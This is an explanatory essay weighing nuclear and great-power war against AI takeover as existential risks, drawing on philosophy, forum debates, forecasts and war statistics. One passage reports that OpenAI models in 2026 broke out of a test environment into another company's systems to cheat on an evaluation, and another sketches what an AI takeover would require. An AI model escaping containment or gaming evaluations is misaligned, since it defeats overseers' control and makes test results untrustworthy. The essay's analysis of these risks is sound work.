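# Nuclear and Great-Power War Compared with Advanced AI as Existential Risks

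## What does it mean to say that war or AI is the larger existential risk?

Most modern lists of things that could permanently ruin humanity's future include both nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of what could kill everyone, cites a count of about 12,500 nuclear warheads worldwide, nearly nine in ten of them American or Russian. The AI danger is newer and more speculative. The fear is that people will build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work, and then lose control of it.

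People who want to protect the long-term future disagree about whether war or AI threatens it more. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a war is, but also, to a surprising extent, about what "more" means.

A great-power war is a direct war between the militarily strongest states. A general war is an all-out great-power war in which the combatants may use any weapon they have, nuclear or not. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future.

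### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such an event. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. The last outcome is usually called lock-in, in which values, rulers or institutions become effectively permanent.

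Human extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to prioritise among long-term dangers, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes all power from humanity, builds a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans around much as people keep giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe even though humans survive. Conversely, the philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if our successors were as intelligent as we are and as capable of a good life.

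If a war causes civilisation to collapse, whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity recovers. Civilisational collapse means the loss of industry, long-distance trade and large-scale government across most of the world. Recovery means the survivors' return to an industrial civilisation; whether they also regain decent institutions is a separate question. Greaves counts an all-out nuclear war as existential if it reduces a much smaller humanity to subsistence and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. Shulman and Thornley stress in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a catastrophe from which humanity recovers does not qualify, even if recovery takes many millennia. A war could therefore kill most people, destroy every large city and set the world back five thousand years without being existential, provided humanity eventually recovered.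 This is why Ord's estimate for an existential nuclear catastrophe is some fifty times lower than his estimate for a full-scale nuclear war.

That can sound callous, and the reasoning behind it goes back to a short passage by another philosopher.

### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

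Parfit's reason is how much time may lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if humanity survives, its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Parfit noted that two quite different groups can accept this. Classical utilitarians, who care about the total sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. Others, who care little about that total but value science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of humanity's best achievements, which were probably still to come.

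The dispute over whether war or AI is the larger risk depends partly on whether the survivors of a war would rebuild. The gap between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is as wide as Parfit says only if the remaining 1 percent do. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people, which sounds like plenty, but if their descendants never get back to an advanced civilisation, the first war is almost as bad as the second. People who think war is the greatest danger usually doubt that survivors would rebuild. Those more worried about AI usually accept that they would, but add that nobody could rebuild after an AI takeover because any survivors would no longer be in control.

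Even a successful recovery involves some loss, and the size of the loss depends on how long the future can be expected to last. *High risk, low reward*, a paper critical of the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, contains a simple model of the future's value. It assumes that every century of human existence is worth the same amount, *v*, and that humanity faces the same chance of extinction, *r*, in each century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which comes to four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

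Suppose (going beyond the paper) that survivors of a terrible war need three centuries to recover, that those centuries are worth nothing, and that the background risk stays the same. The war then reduces the future's expected value by about 0.3 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent per century, and by about 49 percent if it is 20 percent. So Parfit's gap is enormous for someone who expects humanity to be fairly safe in the long run, but much smaller for someone who expects the danger to stay high forever. The people who worry most about existential risk mostly avoid this problem by holding that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall. *High risk, low reward* disputes that belief, and their argument is weaker without it.

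Not everyone accepts that extinction would be so bad, and Greaves lists several reasons for doubt. On "person-affecting" approaches, how bad an outcome is depends on whether it is bad for somebody, so it is unclear how much the absence of future people matters. Views that give very strong priority to preventing suffering may not count early extinction as bad either, and some writers think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better off without them. For a person who counts only people already alive, the two wars differ by about 80 million deaths out of eight billion, and comparing war with AI means comparing expected death tolls. That comparison is worth making (Shulman and Thornley argue that expected death tolls already justify far more government spending on preventing catastrophes), but it does not establish which existential risk is larger.

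### Putting a size on a risk

For those who do accept the long view, the size of a risk is a product of two numbers:

size of the risk = probability of the event × share of the future's value lost if it happens

In one of Greaves's definitions, the share is the drop in the expected value of humanity's future if the event occurs, divided by what humanity would lose through immediate, painless extinction. The drop is measured from the expected value without assuming the event. Immediate, painless extinction therefore scores 100 percent, and a future worse than no future at all would score higher. Greaves calls an event existential when the share is large, and suggests that either 90 percent or 50 percent would be a reasonable threshold.

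For war, the share is an average over very different aftermaths, and people who agree about nearly everything else can end up with opposite rankings if they weight those aftermaths differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance this century of a war big enough to collapse civilisation is 20 percent and the chance of an AI takeover is 3 percent. Suppose also that a takeover or a collapse without recovery loses the whole future, while a collapse followed by recovery loses nothing. Only the chance that the war's survivors never recover varies.

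| Chance that survivors never recover | Size of the war risk | Size of the AI risk | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 3% | AI, by 150 times |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | AI, by 3 times |
| 30% | 6% | 3% | War, by 2 times |

In this example, war becomes the larger existential risk once the chance of no recovery passes 15 percent, even though the estimates of AI risk and of the likelihood of war stay the same. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast of war and still disagree about the ranking. Arguing about geopolitics would not settle their disagreement, which is about what happens to farming, metallurgy and government in the centuries after a nuclear war.

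The assumption that recovery loses nothing is too optimistic, though. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that smaller permanent losses can matter as much as existential catastrophes. Its example is a world government that would cut the chance of extinction by terrorists with bioweapons from 1 percent to zero, but make all later civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If the future is worth 100 when nothing goes wrong, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so accepting the government is the worse choice even though it is safer.

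If the world rebuilt after the invented war is also permanently 5 percent worse than the one it replaced, the top row of the table rises from 0.02 percent to about 1.02 percent, roughly a fiftyfold increase. Nearly all of the war risk in that row then comes from futures in which people do recover. The 30 percent row rises much less in proportion, from 6 percent to 6.7 percent. AI is still the larger risk in the top row, but the size of the war risk there now depends mainly on what sort of society survivors would build, rather than on whether they could rebuild.

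The AI risk needs a similar correction, because a takeover might not destroy all of the future's value. Greaves allows that even an AI with no feelings of its own could create large numbers of beings with good lives. If a takeover destroyed only half of the future's value, the AI risk in the example would be 1.5 percent. Leaving out the 5 percent loss, war would then be the larger risk once the chance of no recovery passed 7.5 percent.

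The two probabilities must also cover the same period, because the risk of war accumulates for as long as the arsenals exist, while much of the risk from AI may come during a single transition to the new technology.

### When one danger feeds another

The discussion so far has covered only war's direct risk, which is the chance that war itself kills everyone or causes a permanent collapse. War also carries an indirect risk, because it can make other catastrophes more likely. An existential risk factor is anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself, and great-power war is the standard example.

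One way a nuclear war could add to existential risk is by weakening humanity's defences against other threats. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: a threat starts to do damage, grows to a global scale, and reaches everyone. Humanity has a chance to stop it at each stage. A nuclear war would remove many of the chances to stop a later threat, such as a pandemic that a functioning world would have contained. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly damage the world's ability to respond to other threats.

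Great-power rivalry can also raise AI risk without any fighting. Shulman and Thornley warn that competing nations may cut corners on safety in a race to build AI as capable as humans. If one did and its AI took over, the result would be both an AI catastrophe and a product of great-power rivalry. In the invented example, the direct war risk is 1 percent and the AI risk is 3 percent. Suppose the AI risk would be only 2 percent without rivalry. Ending rivalry, and the wars with it, would then remove 2 percentage points of risk, and making AI safe would remove 3. Those add up to 5, although the total risk is only about 4, because one point is counted twice. Both figures are valid as measures of how much risk would disappear if its source did, which is also how Ord measures the risk from great-power war. It is a mistake, however, to treat them as separate shares of the total.

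Priority also depends on more than the size of a risk. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile from an organisation that gives career advice, weighs the scale of the problem alongside its solvability (how far effort can reduce it) and its neglectedness (how little people are already doing). To use invented numbers again, suppose a thousand extra people could cut a 6 percent war risk by a hundredth, or 0.06 percentage points, or a 3 percent AI risk by a tenth, or 0.3 percentage points. They would reduce risk five times as much by working on AI, even though it is the smaller risk. 80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that extra people would achieve less by working on war, because thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on preventing it and further progress looks hard.

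### Four diagnoses

With these pieces in place, most of the positions people hold come down to one of four:

- War is the main threat, because it could destroy civilisation's capacity to recover.
- AI is the main threat, because it could leave nobody able to recover, or nobody in control of what follows.
- War matters chiefly because it makes other catastrophes likelier, including those that come from AI.
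- Rivalry between states is the common root, since it can both start a war and push governments to build dangerous technology in a hurry.

People sometimes confuse the view that war worsens other risks with the view that rivalry is the root cause, but the two views judge a long armed peace differently. Decades without a great-power war are mostly good news if war itself makes other catastrophes more likely, but they may not be if rivalry is the root cause. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, yet 80,000 Hours recounts that the world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

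## Why do some people hold that war, not AI, is the main danger?

One of the fullest short statements of this view is *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* (Macias, 2023), posted on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Macias argues that ordinary crises lead towards nuclear war, that a steady risk of such a war makes it nearly certain eventually, that survivors would live in poor and heavily armed societies for centuries, and that nobody has a reliable way to stop human groups from fighting. Macias concludes that people should build advanced AI as fast as they can, though a reader can accept the argument about war without accepting that conclusion.

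The article drew sharp replies there and on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a main subject. The replies are better than the article on several points.

### How a financial crisis could end in nuclear war

Macias describes nuclear war as a funnel. A financial crash, a run of failed harvests or a border dispute does not threaten civilisation by itself, and trade and technology reduce the damage. But each makes war more likely, and a war can escalate into a nuclear exchange. Hypothetically, if a crisis raised the chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to 1 percent a year for five years, it would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk, even if it did little direct damage.

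This account of where nuclear risk comes from seems right, and it implies that keeping economies and harvests stable also helps to prevent nuclear war. However, adding the risk of crises leading to nuclear war to an estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war would count that risk twice, because a decent estimate already includes wars that start in crises.

A crash or border dispute that could lead to war might also lead a frightened government to rush an unsafe AI system into use.

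### A small yearly risk over a long time

Macias writes that an accident "will happen sooner or later" if nothing reduces the risk of nuclear war. If the chance of war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

| Chance of war each year | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Years until war is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
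| 0.3% | 26% | 45% | 231 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 138 |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | 69 |
| 3% | 95% | 99.8% | 23 |

The 1 percent figure comes from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who turned to studying nuclear risk in the 1980s, and his range runs from 0.3 to 3 percent. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) sets out his reasoning. He thinks 10 percent a year is too high, because the world has had about 60 years of nuclear deterrence without anyone using a nuclear weapon in war. And 0.1 percent seems too low, because it would mean that present policies could last about a thousand years before a war destroyed civilisation. He would expect those years to contain about ten crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones, such as the Russo-Georgian war of 2008. His estimate of about 1 percent is therefore a judgement about orders of magnitude, and he concedes that nobody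 can tell a risk of 1 percent from one of 2 percent.

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) used a more formal method and put the expected probability of nuclear war over the historical period it examined at more than 50 percent. This is fairly consistent with Hellman's figure.

A risk of 1 percent a year doesn't fit Macias's remark that each of the 77 years since Hiroshima was "a miracle". At that rate, the chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war is 46 percent. For that chance to be one in a thousand, the risk would have to be about 8.6 percent a year, close to the level that Hellman rules out.

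The formula also assumes no lasting decline in the risk. If the risk starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a fiftieth every year, the chance of a war ever happening is only about 39 percent. But a risk that goes up and down around a steady average adds up almost exactly like a constant one, so Macias's argument doesn't require every year to be equally dangerous.

Macias's evidence on that point is mostly personal history. Born in 1977, Macias remembers 1983 as the most dangerous year, when Moscow seriously considered that a NATO exercise might be cover for an attack. From 1991 to the mid-2010s the danger seemed to be fading as economies converged, elites in different countries mixed, and wealth came to depend more on education and technology than on land. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea enlarged its arsenal.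 This history is a fair reason not to rely on gradual progress, but it is weaker evidence that the risk cannot fall, since by Macias's own account it fell for about 25 years.

Jackson Wagner, the article's most thorough critic on the EA Forum, pointed out that the same arithmetic applies to AI. A nuclear risk of 0.5 percent a year comes to about 15 percent over thirty years, and Wagner doubted that this was more than the total risk of an AI catastrophe over the same period. The table also counts wars, not existential catastrophes, and most of the dispute is about how likely a war is to cause an existential catastrophe.

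### What the war would leave behind

In the LessWrong thread on *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy*, a commenter took "existential risk" to mean the risk that the human population goes to zero, and asked how nuclear war could cause that. The commenter thought it barely possible that a war would kill 80 percent of people, and asked what would then kill the other 20 percent and why some of them wouldn't survive as hunters, gatherers and small farmers. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also says that people "carelessly" call nuclear war an existential risk.

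Macias conceded that even a full nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, followed by the worst nuclear winter (cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities), would not kill everybody. But extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and Macias thinks the aftermath would be permanently bad.

Macias claims that "not a single open society would survive". The survivors would live under military aristocracies or regimes like North Korea's, or in lawless regions until a stronger neighbour invaded. Every state would seek nuclear supremacy above all else. Macias calls this a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who described life without government as a war of all against all. If recovery takes a thousand years and a major nuclear war comes every 150, the world never recovers. With a steady risk averaging one war per 150 years, the chance of a thousand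 years without one is about one in 800.

In this picture, the survivors have to be too poor to rebuild yet rich enough to keep making warheads and missiles, and these conditions conflict. A society that has lost its industry can't fight a nuclear war every 150 years once the old stockpile has decayed, while one with enough industry to do so has already recovered materially, although its government may be dreadful. Macias seems to expect mostly the second case, so this is a claim about bad institutions lasting for centuries. The claim that no open society would survive is also very strong, since a war between NATO and Russia might leave most of Africa and South America unbombed, and several democracies are there.

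On LessWrong, Macias wrote that a full nuclear exchange would kill tens of millions of people in the first week, that nuclear winter would raise the death toll into the billions, and that the social order would not survive. A commenter asked why nuclear war should cause collapse when the world wars had not. Europe survived the First World War and a flu pandemic at the same time, and China survived a Japanese invasion during a civil war. Macias never answered this directly. The world wars show that states can keep governing after losing enormous numbers of people. But farms and factories kept working across whole continents during those wars, so they are much weaker evidence about a war after which harvests fail nearly everywhere.

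Macias's technical claims were weaker. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment, and Macias claimed that this would destroy power systems and most electronics. The commenter accepted that the pulse would damage the grid but cited Wikipedia for the view that most vehicles and mobile phones would keep working. Macias answered with a passage listing many kinds of equipment that are "potentially vulnerable", which does not show that most of it would fail. Macias also called the effects of radiation on food chains under-researched, but did not return to the point after the commenter replied that scientists know a good deal about them and that long-lived isotopes account for a smaller share of the radiation from a bomb than from a reactor accident.

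When pressed for evidence that society would collapse, Macias compared the request to demanding a randomised trial of parachutes. But unlike a fall without a parachute, a large nuclear war has never happened, so nobody has observed its effects on society.

A comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another EA Forum post, gives a more careful version of the idea. The commenter grants that concern for future generations would favour work on AI if casualties and local damage were all that mattered, but argues that a war that wrecked the nuclear powers could also break international cooperation and "reroll" the fortunate accidents that produced modern liberal democracy. It could also release other arsenals, such as biological weapons, while weakening defences against them. On this view, most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. The argument doesn't depend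 on claims about phones or fallout, or on every open society disappearing.

Wagner also accepted part of this, agreeing that nuclear wars would probably leave a poorer, more hateful and more warlike world. Wagner thought this made the prospect of recovery less comforting but still worth something, whereas a superintelligent AI seemed more likely to end human life completely.

### What an empty sky says about war and AI

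Macias's most unusual argument comes from astronomy. The galaxy contains about 100 billion stars, many of them far older than the Sun, yet nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. One possible answer is that almost nothing gets past some step, called the Great Filter, on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation spread across the stars. If that step lies in humanity's future, something destroys nearly every civilisation like ours. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) includes both nuclear war and destructive superintelligence among the candidates.

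Macias thinks AI doesn't explain why we see no alien civilisations. A civilisation destroyed by war falls silent, but an AI that kills its makers survives them and can spread across the galaxy at least as fast as they could have. Macias calls nuclear war a likely "alien killer" and AI "only an alien replacer". Since we see no replacers, Macias infers that nuclear risk is substantially higher than AI risk.

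The point about AI is older than the article. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who observed that an unfriendly superintelligence can't be the disaster that explains why we see no sign of alien civilisations, "because that should be visible". This assumes that the AI outlives its makers, wants to expand, and leaves traces that astronomers could see. Garrett (2024), by contrast, considers AI as an explanation for the silence in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that once AI can run a civilisation's industry by itself, it is hard to explain why nothing would send out even quiet probes. An AI that ruined its makers and then broke down, or had no interest in other stars, would leave silence behind,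 but this would have to happen almost every time to explain why we see no one.

So Macias is probably right that AI is a poor candidate for the Great Filter. It doesn't follow that war is a good one.

To explain why we see no other civilisations, a filter has to stop practically all of them. If 100,000 civilisations in the galaxy's history had built nuclear weapons and war had permanently finished 99 percent of them, a thousand would be left, and it takes only one to fill the galaxy. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* suggests that war would need around a 99.999 percent chance of destroying each civilisation to explain the silence, and notes that every year without a nuclear war makes such a high chance less believable. If war destroyed 99.999 percent of civilisations within 200 years of their first nuclear bomb, at a steady rate, only 1 percent would get through the first 80 years, as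 humanity has.

Macias's concession adds to this problem, because a war that leaves survivors doesn't explain why we see no alien civilizations unless the survivors never recover. Bostrom calls a thousand years "a sneeze" on this timescale. Some planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so a species there could have failed a thousand times and still arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. War could be the Great Filter only if the Hobbesian trap held almost permanently on nearly every planet.

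A more mundane explanation for the silence is that civilisations hardly ever arise. Complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and as far as anyone knows this happened only once. If that step or the origin of life is the filter, the sky would be empty whatever usually happens to civilisations that build nuclear weapons or AI. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* describes an extreme possibility in which intelligent life is almost impossibly rare and only one civilisation in ten survives the arrival of superintelligent AI.

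The biggest problem with the argument is that an AI that served its makers well would expand into space too. An empty sky is evidence that few civilisations get as far as building such an AI. It is hardly any evidence about what share of those civilisations lose control of it, which is what people mean by AI risk.

Wagner raised a different objection to the argument. If an AI spreads at close to the speed of light, it arrives soon after the first light that could have revealed it. An AI that set out from 100,000 light years away at 99.9 percent of light speed would arrive about 100 years after its own light, whereas at 10 percent of light speed the gap would be 900,000 years. Many fast AIs could therefore be on their way while the sky still looks empty. Wagner cited a model by Hanson and colleagues, which Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*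 (2022) reviews. The model distinguishes "loud" aliens, who expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, from "quiet" ones, who do not do all three. Against the speed argument, a commenter on the older post argued that if fast expanders were common, they would already have taken most of the planets where a civilisation could arise this late, so it would be surprising to find the Earth still unclaimed.

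### "The bombs exist and AGI does not"

A simpler argument for worrying about war is that nuclear bombs exist and artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not. In 2023 Macias doubted that AGI was close, because cars could not yet drive themselves in big cities and Boston Dynamics' impressive robots had not reached homes or battlefields. One reader replied that driving was a bad test, because evolution had specialised humans for moving quickly in groups through a complicated landscape.

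That evidence is also out of date. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several large cities. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. This was far from a takeover, but sceptics could still treat such behaviour as hypothetical when Macias wrote.

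Part of the argument still holds. To take over, an AI would probably have to keep itself running on computers its owners don't control, defeat human countermeasures, and be capable enough to prevail over safer systems with greater numbers and resources. Nobody has seen all of these together. A nuclear war needs only existing equipment and a decision by a few people. Wagner agreed in 2023 that nuclear war was a more likely cause of death that year than AI, and found it plausible that war was among the most likely causes of death for someone Macias's age. At 45, the chance of dying from any cause is about 0.5 percent a year, so a nuclear risk of 0.2 percent a year would put war near the top of the list.

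But the accumulation argument adds up the chance of war over a century or two. It makes no sense to then dismiss AI because of what it couldn't do in April 2023 or can't do today.

### Rivalry as the underlying problem

In AI research, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Macias applies the term to people and argues that the most intractable alignment problem is between human groups. He asks how someone who designed an ideal republic in Switzerland could export it to Russia, China and North Korea against the wishes of the ruthless people in power there. Wagner answers that China and Russia both gave up central planning to keep pace with richer economies, and that better-run democracies might exert similar pressure again. But Wagner admits that rulers object much less to changing their economic system than to changing the political system that keeps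 them in charge.

Macias has good grounds for calling this problem unsolved, but weaker grounds for calling it harder than controlling a superhuman AI. People have avoided nuclear war for about eighty years, even if by luck, and they have no experience with an AI more capable than themselves.

The political scientist Nathan Sears developed a more systematic account of rivalry and survival. Sears argued that threats of humanity's own making, including nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI, have changed the material conditions of international politics. Sears called the new condition "survival interdependence", meaning that each state's survival depends more and more on what other states do, whether or not its leaders recognise this. Treating such threats as matters of national security can make them worse. For example, a government that builds more missiles to protect its own people gives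 its rival a reason to do the same, which puts both populations in more danger. Sears proposed adding "existential security" as a separate concept alongside national security and human security (the safety of individual people). In March 2023 Sears presented a paper called *Great Power Rivalry and Human Survival* at a conference in Montreal, and died in a fire in the city the next day, aged 35.

Sears gives a better basis for Macias's worry about human groups but does not support ranking war above AI. If rivalry drives states into both arms races and AI races, it is a reason to fear both.

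Some people put war first partly because they think the public has stopped paying attention to it. Hellman's co-author Vinton Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols, borrows Hellman's image of a man in an explosive vest who sits down beside you and explains that the buttons are in Washington and Moscow. You would run, yet society has "sat here" for decades. Hellman thinks efforts to reduce the danger will make little progress until someone shows that the risk is clearly unacceptable, while Cerf doubts that a numerical estimate would persuade many people. Public indifference doesn't necessarily mean the problem is neglected, since 80,000 Hours observes that thousands of professionals already work on preventing war.

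More recent concern about nuclear weapons often involves AI. Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear nonproliferation, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that nuclear weapons are still the first thing she thinks of when she hears "existential risks", but that AI has "supercharged" the threat from them. She describes an 18-month project that brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its main finding was that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing dangers and the way they interact. If that is right, even someone sure that nuclear war is the main danger has reason to care how armed forces use AI.

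## How likely is a great-power war, and how large could it become?

Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year is based on the nuclear age, which is only about eighty years old. Political scientists have counted wars between great powers over a much longer period.

### Two wars a century

The political scientist Jack Levy counted ten "general wars" in the past 500 years, meaning wars in which at least two-thirds of the great powers took part and battle deaths exceeded 1,000 per million people. Stephen Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of great-power conflict, converts Levy's count into a 2 percent chance each year, or about an 80 percent chance of at least one such war by 2100. Levy also reviewed seven different counts, which average 1.5 wars per century. At that rate, the chance by 2100 is about 70 percent.

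Nobody has fought a general war since 1945. If the chance of one were 2 percent a year, there would be about a 20 percent chance of going 80 years without one, so the long peace is some evidence, though not very strong, that the risk has fallen. It has plausibly fallen because nuclear weapons make war with another nuclear power look suicidal, trade makes war expensive, and democracies (under 10 percent of countries in 1945 and about half now) almost never fight each other.

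Suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that the old 2 percent annual risk of general war would continue and that it had dropped to 0.5 percent. Eighty years without such a war had a 20 percent chance at the old rate and a 67 percent chance at the lower one, so that person should now think there is about a 23 percent chance that the old rate still holds. That chance would be 17 percent even if the alternative had been no risk at all. Weighting the 2 and 0.5 percent rates by their updated probabilities, 23 and 77 percent, gives about a 42 percent chance of a general war by 2100. Clare, who also adjusts the historical rate for the possibility that war has become rarer, estimates a 45 percent chance of a major great-power war by then.

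Clare also estimates a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050. This estimate is easy to confuse with the first, but it covers much smaller wars. It counts any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. Two wars have met that definition in the roughly 80 years since 1945. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, and China and India fought a border war in 1962. That rate would suggest a slightly less than 50% chance of another by 2050, so Clare's one-in-three estimate already includes some decline in how often such wars occur.

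*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested whether large wars really became rarer after 1945. It used the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset generated many simulated histories by keeping the date of each real war and drawing its size at random from the whole record. If the decline were real, the decades after 1945 should have unusually few large wars compared with these simulated histories.

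Large wars became less frequent after 1939, but the decline could be due to chance. From 1940 to 2003 there were five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. When histories were simulated with a constant risk of war, 62 percent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

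War may still have declined, although people sometimes take this result to mean that it hasn't. A test that needs another century of peace to detect a change will miss many real changes, and Clauset claims only to rule out a dramatic one. The test also covers all wars between states, so it can't show whether the great powers in particular have become more careful with each other.

Nuclear deterrence may also have made wars rarer but deadlier. If it made great-power wars ten times less likely but ten times deadlier, the expected number of deaths would be the same. Clare is unsure which effect is bigger.

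### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to pool people's forecasts, as the website Metaculus does with predictions from thousands of people. Its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* requires more than 10 million deaths and the involvement of countries with over 30 percent of the world's economy or half its population. *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) and *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) require only about 1,000 battle deaths, while *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war by 2050?* (2020) requires only one detonation. The page for *No non-test nuclear detonations before 2035* (2019) also lists a question about "global thermonuclear war", which requires either three countries to detonate at least ten sizeable warheads each outside their own territory, or two countries to detonate at least fifty each.

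| Event | Forecast in 2023 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World War Three before 2050 | 20% | 22% (September 2026) |
| US–China war before 2035 | 17% | 15% (November 2025) |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | 20% | 10% (October 2025) |
| Nuclear weapon used in war by 2050 | 31% | 25% (November 2025) |
| Global thermonuclear war by 2070 | 11% | 11% (November 2025) |

These estimates change over time and are sometimes inconsistent. Metaculus put the chance of World War Three at 25 percent in June 2026 and 22 percent three months later. It also gives a US–China war the same 15 percent chance before 2035 as before 2050, which would imply no risk in the fifteen years between, though far fewer people answered the 2050 question.

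Still, the World War Three figure is not far from what the historical record suggests. Clauset calculates that if the underlying risk of war has not changed since 1823, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. That is about 13 percent by 2050, though for a somewhat larger war than the one in the Metaculus question.

Forecasts of a large nuclear war are lower. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, the median superforecaster said 1 percent, and a sample of the American public said 10 percent. Spread over twenty years, the experts' figure is about 0.25 percent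 a year, just below the bottom of Hellman's range, and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 percent.

It is hard to know which group to believe, because nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues describe, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but there was an 80 percent chance of that even if the forecast was right. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats disagreement among skilled forecasters and experts as a rough measure of how uncertain their forecasts are. By that measure, the forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain by at least a factor of five.

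A 2022 tournament gives more reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2024 study, asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, by 2050. The median superforecaster said 1.83 percent. In the 2024 study, superforecasters gave only 1 percent for a death toll of 10 million, with a deadline about five years earlier. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller toll should have had the higher probability. The mismatch is large, although the two groups were not the same people and the tournament took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

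Estimates depend partly on which past events forecasters count. Some forecasters in the tournament started from zero nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, while others started from the one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 1945. One team found that such choices could change the answer tenfold or more. Some who started from zero used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 4 percent a year, which is too high to narrow the estimate much.

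### Most wars are small and a few are enormous

The median war in the Correlates of War data killed about 8,000 soldiers, but the average was 334,000. The Second World War, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for more than half the total. Without it, the average drops to about 160,000.

Data like these have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than they would be for something like height. Clauset imagines Americans with the same average height as now, but with heights that follow a power law, one of the heaviest-tailed patterns. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random there could go a long time without suspecting that giants existed. For the same reason, decades of small wars are weak evidence of how large the next big one might be.

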